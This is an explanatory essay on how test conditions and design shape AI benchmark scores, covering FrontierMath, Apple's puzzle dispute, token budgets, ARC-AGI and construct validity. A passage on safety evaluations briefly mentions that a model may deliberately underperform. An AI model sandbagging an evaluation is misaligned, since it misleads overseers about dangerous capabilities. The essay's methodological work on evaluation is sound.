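OpenAI's o3-mini got very different early scores on FrontierMath when several conditions changed together. In early 2025, Epoch AI ran the model at its high setting, and it scored 11%. OpenAI reported that the same model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, and about 20% with eight tries and without the tool. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computation or a different set of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had seen the model's reasoning from the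 high-scoring run and said it was extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors. He believed that the public had no way to get that performance from the model.

Both scores may have been accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each possible cause contributed to the gap of more than 20 points. (The rise in CritPt scores under a different grader and with tools is hard to interpret for the same reason.) Someone who saw only the 11% would have underestimated what o3-mini could do, while the 32% alone would have led them to overestimate what they could get from it.

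### Average scores and best-of-several scores

There are two common ways to summarise repeated attempts. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of items that the model solves in at least one of them. If a model has a probability p of solving an item on each independent attempt, then for that item

expected mean@k = p

expected pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

More attempts make mean@k more precise but don't raise its expected value. Pass@k can only rise or stay level. How fast it rises depends on whether the model keeps solving the same questions. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 of 100 questions, and another has a 30% chance of solving any question on each attempt. Both have an expected mean@5 of 30%, but expected pass@5 is 30% for the first and about 83% for the second.

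Evaluators can estimate pass@k more precisely by making more than k attempts. With n attempts at an item, of which c succeed, the estimate is the chance that a random k of them include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@2 of 1 − 28/45, or 38%, compared with an average success rate of 20% per attempt.

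Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 of the benchmark's hardest problems twice and solved six each time. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so it must have solved four twice, four once and 40 never. Mean@2 is 12.5% and pass@2 is 16.7%.

If GPT-5 Pro had had the same 12.5% chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs. If it had solved the same problems each time, the total would have been six. The actual total was closer to six, so most of the failures were not bad luck on a single attempt. Some of the differences between the runs may come from the set-up, though, because the first run used the web app, with search and code execution, and the second used Epoch AI's own software.

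Readers need to know which measure a score uses. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% on the same tier for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but the GPT-5.4 figure is pass@10, which gives the model ten chances, while the Pro figure is a single score. Without the label, a reader might think the two results were the same achievement.

Mean@k suits someone who will act on the first answer, while pass@k suits someone who can easily recognise a success, such as a programmer with a good test suite. But pass@k can be nearly meaningless; for example, random guessing on four-option questions has a pass@5 of 76%.

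### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument about test conditions began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that leading reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain size. Reasoning models write out working, often at length, before they answer. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

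- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
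- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given order.

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to near zero on all four puzzles as they grew. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

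In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, treated the results as a serious setback for them. He conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

#### What the critics got right

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the failures had nothing to do with reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the answer for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit, so models were certain to score zero on anything above 12 disks. River Crossing had a similar problem, because the test specified a boat that holds three, and six or more pairs can't cross in it.

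Lawsen also changed the answer format, asking models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models succeeded at a high rate in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure, but the result makes it hard to believe that the models didn't know the method.

Lawrence Chan repeated the Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list without working it out. This explains the shrinking amount of working more simply than a limit on reasoning does. Chan also noticed that models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a more common name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Some then gave the right answer even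 though their working hadn't reached it, which suggests that they had memorized the solution. When a new prompt raises a score, the gain can therefore come from memory as well as from skill.

#### What the objections left standing

Apple's researchers replied in a revised version. They dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and pointed out that the collapse came well before either limit. On Hanoi it began at seven or eight disks. Listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. On River Crossing, models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its outputs switched off didn't remove the collapse.

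They refused to allow tools, comparing this to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand although software could do it. The comparison is fair if the exam measures working by hand. It doesn't support a broader conclusion about reasoning, because the better choice for a long, mechanical problem is often to write a program.

Later re-runs changed some of these conditions separately. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi a few moves at a time, restarting from the current position, so that no answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, the results were worse, and the pair often kept making legal moves without getting closer to a solution. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled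 with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The output limit therefore did not fully explain the Hanoi failures, and the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty for River Crossing.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a separate model call for each move, discarded responses that showed signs of trouble, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If a model gives the right move with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right move wins the vote with probability

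1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that is right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million moves in a row without an error. If it instead answers repeatedly at each step until one move leads by four votes, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 100 million per move, and the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time.

Voting works only if the errors are random. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors in Checker Jumping often weren't random, and that models kept making the same mistake on a few hard steps. A typical mistake was losing a checker when copying a long row of the same colour, and more votes just confirmed it. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combined the predictions. They supplied the strategy and allowed no outside tools. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, then solved the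 puzzle in 80% of attempts with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves. In Apple's original test, models' accuracy had collapsed at about four of each colour.

This took an estimated 43.5 million tokens per solution, about 680 times the original limit. The software also kept track of the position and organised the votes, so the result reflects the model and software together. It shows that the point where performance collapsed could move a long way without any change to the puzzle, but not that GPT-5.2 would have written out 323 moves correctly by itself.

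The low scores thus partly reflected a real weakness, because the 2025 models couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even when they knew the method and had room for the answer. The larger claim about fundamental barriers rested on the same scores and has held up much less well. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck attributes the failures to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks they exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, and that newer models have raised this limit unevenly. Rerunning the solvable versions on current models, with the original prompts and a range of budgets, would help to test both views.

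Code execution should be tested separately, because writing a program and running it are different aids. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) separates them on another task that needs many steps. Two models kept a successful program and its earlier output but were told that they could no longer run code. Their accuracy was 0.4% or lower, and chances to reflect and revise didn't help. When the larger model could run code, it often needed only one tool call, even on a much deeper problem.

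### Plotting the score against the budget

Rerunning a test once with a bigger budget shows whether the original limit held the score down, but not whether the new limit still does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore measured scores over a range of budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines three changes: more tokens, summaries of earlier work that let a model continue past its memory limit, and repeated submissions. Larger token budgets substantially improved results in several areas, including cybersecurity, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. Repeated submissions helped broadly, while the value of the other aids varied by benchmark.

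In some runs, models also received feedback on whether a submission was correct. This is realistic for breaking into a computer, where success is usually obvious, but not for an unsolved question in chemistry. On a multiple-choice test, it would let a model try each option until one was accepted. Scores obtained with this feedback need a separate label.

Newer models gained more from large budgets, so a fixed limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do. It can also hide progress when two generations score alike at a small budget and differ only at a larger one. AISI's researchers recommend publishing the score as a function of the budget and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. The Decoder adds that the tokens a task requires grow with the time a human expert would need, so low limits are most misleading on long tasks.

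If the score is still rising at the largest token budget, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help under that set-up, though a different method might. On Checker Jumping, for example, extra votes on single moves helped little, but looking ahead did help.

Some scores stay low even with more computation. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracks agents that try to improve other models by training them. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, the hardest test in the study, roughly 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily have been chance. The agents mostly spent the extra tokens refining the strategy they had started with. Scores that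 barely rise as the budget grows are much better evidence of a missing ability than one low score at one budget.

### Whether default settings are the right ones

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, Goel argues against measuring models as they come, without elaborate prompts or software, which benchmark builders often say they want to do. Goel's reason is that a benchmark was never hard if a few lines of prompting are enough to saturate it. Developers can also train a model to behave as though it had the helpful prompt, a technique called context distillation, and the benchmark would then stop being useful even though the underlying skill had not improved.

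There is also a good case for testing with default settings. Most people don't know which instruction would double their results, and many wouldn't think to look for one. A railway choosing a model for its enquiry desk should care that travellers who type ordinary questions will get 30% accuracy. A model that reaches 68% only with a special instruction is worse for them than one that reaches it without.

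But this is an argument for measuring defaults, not for calling the test hard. The railway's 30% is evidence about a product, and anyone who presents it as proof that models can't read timetables has to explain the 68%. The simplest solution is to publish both figures, with the full prompts and limits, so readers can see how much the score depends on the user.

The kind of help in the prompt also matters. "Show your working and give the time as 12:15" specifies the output the team wants. A prompt that explains how to handle footnotes about Sundays supplies part of the skill, so a high score with it would show only that the model can follow the explanation. Builders can test for this by giving the same prompt to people or weaker models and seeing how much easier the task becomes.

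### When a low score is used as reassurance

These choices matter most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. One verified success shows that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions tested. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone else might use a better prompt, add tools or pay for more attempts. Weak elicitation understates what a model can do, so on a safety test it makes the model look safer than it is.

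AISI reported in March 2026 that tests with modest compute limits underestimate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. It found that raising the token limit meaningfully increased estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, beyond which the model's success rate drops below 50%. A forecast based on estimates made with the lower limit could therefore predict that dangerous capabilities will arrive later than they actually will.

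Repeated attempts create a similar gap. A model that fails all 50 tasks in a test could still have a success rate of almost 6%, by the earlier calculation for zero scores. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 similar targets would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. If failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, pass@k is the relevant measure, and a mean of zero on a small test provides little reassurance.

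According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI acknowledges that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and advises reading any estimate of cyber risk alongside the compute budget behind it. Past some point, extra tokens stop raising the score. Evaluators can set the budget at what a plausible attacker could afford, then check whether the score has levelled off at that budget. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025.

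A safety report that relies on a low score should state the largest budget tried, the tools, the number of attempts, who wrote the prompts and how long they spent improving them. It should also say whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. Even with careful elicitation, a score may be low because the model deliberately underperformed.

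## Checking that the difficulty comes from the intended skill

A benchmark can have correct answer keys, fair grading and generous test conditions and still be hard for the wrong reason, like the timetable test made from faded scans. Similarly, a science exam tests recall instead of the intended reasoning if every question depends on an obscure constant.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

Most benchmark papers give readers little help with this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Each paper introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search narrowed the initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445. For each paper, a reviewer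 answered 21 questions about the skill, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the skill it meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test measures that skill | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
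| Gave error bars or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged almost half of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* puts the share of papers without a clear definition at about half, presumably because it counts some contested definitions as unclear. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because a paper could count by pointing out that its tasks came from real work.

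These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything published after 2024.

Bean and colleagues recommend that builders define the skill, measure only that skill, choose tasks that represent it, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the items in training, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the skill. To measure only the skill, builders can separately test any other ability the items require. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for example, require reading, reasoning and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an unevaluated expression as the answer and letting the grader calculate it, so that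 a model doesn't lose the point for a multiplication slip.

### Comparing people who have the skill with people who lack it

If a test measures a skill, people who have the skill should score higher than people who lack it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the standard example. In 2023 Rein and colleagues, who built it, gave the questions to people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field, and they got 65% right. Similarly educated people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%, and correcting for this implies that the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

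If the questions had been hard mainly because of confusing wording, both experts and non-experts should have struggled. The result also shows that general education, effort and a search engine weren't enough to do well. GPT-4 scored 39%, close to the non-experts' score, which gave readers good reason to think it lacked expertise.

Even the experts missed a third of the questions, and discounting clear mistakes they later recognised raised their score only to 74%. A gap between the groups doesn't show which part of expertise matters. Geneticists know more obscure gene names than physicists do, so a trivia quiz about genes would separate the two groups just as well as a test of genetic reasoning would.

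GPQA Diamond, the subset that most developers report, includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts missed. The gap between expert and non-expert scores on those questions is therefore partly a result of the selection, just as a model scores zero on a test if every question it answered correctly was removed. New experts and non-experts would have to take the test to show how large the gap is.

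Human results can mislead if a paper doesn't explain how it calculated them. The announcement of ARC-AGI-2 reported that every task had been solved by at least two people. Suppose ten people try each task, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. At least two will succeed on 99.8% of the tasks, although the average person scores 60%. Even if each person has only a 30% chance, at least two will succeed on 85% of the tasks. This measure, a version of pass@k for people, is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but it isn't comparable to a model's score from a single attempt at each task.

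Builders therefore have to report whether a human baseline is the average person's score, the best person's, or the share of items that at least one person solved. They should say who took part, how participants were recruited and paid, how many attempted each item, and how many dropped out or were excluded. Readers also need to know the time limit, the tools people could use, and whether people and models saw the items in the same form and had the same grader. The average needs an error bar, especially if only a few people took part.

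If the timetable team tested ticket clerks and people who rarely take trains, the clerks should do much better. If both groups scored 35% on the faded scans, and the clerks did far better on clean copies, most of the difficulty would come from the faded print.

### Changing the suspected obstacle and keeping the skill

A more direct check is to remove the suspected obstacle and run the test again. The timetable team could type out its scanned pages and ask the same 100 questions. If the score rose from 30% to 85%, the scans would account for most of the failures. If it rose only to 33%, most of the failures would have another cause, most likely poor timetable reading. When the suspected obstacle is an obscure fact, builders can put the fact in the prompt, much as the repaired SciCode test does with its expert notes.

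Researchers have used this check most on the ARC-AGI series. François Chollet introduced the original ARC in 2019 to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

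Both newer versions started with very low scores. Pure language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 at launch, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in the 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2%.

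#### Seeing the grid or finding the rule

Because people find the puzzles easy, many commentators took the low scores as evidence that models reason badly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were failing to see the grids correctly, and tested this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* using three datasets of similar puzzles. In one condition, a model received all the images and answered in one step. In the other, it first described each image in words, without seeing the rest of the puzzle, and then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. Describing the images one at a time couldn't reveal the rule, because finding the rule requires comparing them.

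Success rose by 11 to 13 points on every dataset. On Mini-ARC, which uses smaller grids, GPT-4o went from 8% to 20%. On another dataset, the weak model LLaVA-1.5 went from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' working and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This probably overstates perception's role, because they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. When a model misreads a grid, its answer doesn't show whether it would have found the rule after reading the grid correctly. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the number of correct answers rose by only 7.

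*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same 480 puzzles as images and as text in which each colour was written as a number. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text but only 5.6% as images, or 29.2% when it could analyse the images with Python. People, who saw images, solved 73.0%.

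On these puzzles, then, most of o3's failures with images weren't caused by an inability to find rules. But switching from images to text also changed the skill being tested somewhat. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state their rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the text version, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by colour number, although the numbers were arbitrary labels. The text removed one obstacle but added a pattern that people looking at colours would never see. Models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so their text scores overstated their understanding of it. With images, many of the models' rules were right even though their grids were wrong.

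Beger and colleagues also point out that nearly all ARC evaluations, including the official competitions, use text, so trouble with images can't directly explain the low official scores. Trouble with the text format might, though, since Wang and colleagues note that people find the puzzles much harder as rows of numbers.

#### Memory between moves

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, studied 160 ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models scored below 1%, and the foundation traced the low scores to three recurring kinds of error.

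A model's settings can also lower its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports scores both with its standard software, which passes on only the notes a model saves, and with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning from move to move. The GPT-6 Astra row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and uses the model's maximum effort setting. The other rows come from Faisal.

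| Model | Standard software | With its reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter doesn't tell the model anything new about the games, so most of the points these models lost under the standard software came from losing track of their own reasoning. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test four others: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. This skill also affects comparisons between models, since Gemini 4 Argon is 20.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and 2.5 behind in the other. The standard version treats all developers' models alike, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep it. These results are for later models, so they don't establish why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored below 1%.

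More elaborate software gives less clear evidence. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. The system has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It also replays games with low scores and keeps the better result. Testing a model of the game is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, so some of the gain comes from the software supplying that skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) likewise attributes high competition scores to many design and training choices working together.

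Even a perfect score would leave it unclear how much the puzzles show about reasoning in general. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that they cover only one part of reasoning, because scientific reasoning almost always involves stating hypotheses and evidence in language. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, so part of the test seems to require much less than general intelligence.

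### Looking for ways to score without the skill

Obstacles unrelated to the intended skill make a test harder, and shortcuts make it easier. A low score at launch doesn't rule out shortcuts, because models may start using them only after developers begin competing on the test. Goel's essay, *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, gives two examples.

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of questions about images, such as diagrams and charts. Goel reports that at least half of them can be answered correctly without the image. If a model scores 50% without the images and 70% with them, the images have taken it only 40% of the way from its first score to a perfect one, since (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. The questions that need no image may still test subject knowledge well, but they can't show that a model understands images.

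Agent tasks have shortcuts too. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one powerful chip, with web access, to improve small language models on set tasks. People treat it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. The time and hardware are too limited for most training methods, so the most promising strategy is distillation, in which the agent trains the small model on answers a stronger model has already written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best agents when Goel wrote, used distillation in most of their runs.

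Whether training on other models' outputs is a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to show. An agent that finds good training data and uses it well has done useful engineering for someone who wants a better small model. But a developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent could improve that model. Running PostTrainBench again with other models' outputs blocked would show how much the agents can do without them.

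Builders can look for shortcuts before launch by withholding something essential, such as the image, the question or the document, and seeing how far scores fall. They can also train a small model on similar items and read its answers, or give a coding agent the whole benchmark and ask for ways to cheat. Goel suggests imagining a model that has practised on similar items until it scores 90%, and asking what it still couldn't do. For the timetable test, the answer might be any journey with a change of trains. The builders could then add such journeys or make a narrower claim.

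### Comparing scores with other benchmarks

Scores on a new test should also correlate with scores on existing measures of the same skill, and less strongly with measures of other things. If scores on the timetable test followed scores on reading blurred receipts more closely than scores on typed scheduling problems, the builders should suspect that the difficulty comes from reading the scans.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compare many tests at once. They treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats one question:

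score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's overall capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is again the logistic curve. They estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one older test, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

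Suppose results from other models put a new benchmark at D = 2.2 and α = 3. The formula predicts 22% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5. If GPT-5 scores only 25%, the new benchmark may require a skill that GPT-5 lacks and the other benchmarks barely test. Or it may have a defect that affects GPT-5 in particular, such as a grader that rejects GPT-5's answer format, and the score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

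Claude models score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, and higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Several Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers have concentrated on different skills. A defect in the test better explains GPT-5.6-Sol's low score on PHYBench, where the model rose from last to first of three after the audit. Telling a defect from a real difference in skill requires reading the failures and checking whether models that do well on related tests also do well on the new one.

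The formula is much less helpful when every model does badly, because D, like the difficulty of a single item, then rises to fit the low scores and no model falls short of its prediction. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of D for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models have scored well on them. Moderate misses are also normal, since the predictions explained an average of about 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

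### How the mix of difficulties can reverse a ranking

Two tests of the same skill can rank two models differently, even if every question on both tests is sound. For example, if model A gets 90% of easy timetable questions and 20% of hard ones, and model B gets 80% and 40%, then A scores higher on a test of easy questions and B scores higher on a test of hard ones.

| Mix of questions | Model A | Model B |
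|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 76% | 72% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 34% | 48% |

The models are the same in every row, but B scores higher than A when fewer than two thirds of the questions are easy. A team that discards its easy questions to get a low launch score would therefore report that B is better, even though A is the better choice for a railway whose passengers mostly ask easy questions.

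*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which two models must rank in the same order on a benchmark as on the mix of question difficulties that matters to the user. Let W be the average distance questions would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to turn the benchmark's mix into the user's. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models' scores changes along that scale. The gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the user's mix by at most L × W, so the ranking is the same on both if the gap on the user's mix is larger than L × W.

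If the easy questions in the timetable example are at 0.25 on the scale and the hard ones are at 0.75, B goes from 10 points behind to 20 ahead over half the scale. If that change is steady, L is 60 points. Turning one mix into the other means moving 60% of the questions by 0.5, so W is 0.30 and L × W is 18 points. Both leads in the table (4 and 14 points) are smaller than that, so a reversal was possible.

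Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulties. The difference, W, was at least 0.10 for ten of them. They recommend an even spread only as a default when nobody has said which difficulties matter. Eight benchmarks also had no questions in a range covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale, so a model could improve a lot on tasks in that range without its score changing.

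### An easy test that still separates models

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, shows that an easy test can reveal a lot. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 short prompts in groups of four related prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

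The top five models get 96% to 98% right on single attempts but average 85.8% when every attempt across a group has to succeed. Across all 18 models, the difference between solving a group at least once and solving it every time ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Someone automating a task that has to work every time would learn more from these figures than from a research-level exam on which all 18 models scored near zero.

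The 85.8% is probably lower than the same models' reliability on everyday questions of similar difficulty, because the prompts aren't a representative sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they kept only prompts where a failure would look absurd.

The test's builders took care to make failures interpretable. An early set of 500 prompts often mixed several skills in one question, so they divided the material into 23 narrow abilities and wrote each starting prompt to test only one. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps much less on perception than on text. Failures of perception would count against the test on the faded timetables, but not on the question about the neon sign, where perception is the skill the builders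 set out to measure.
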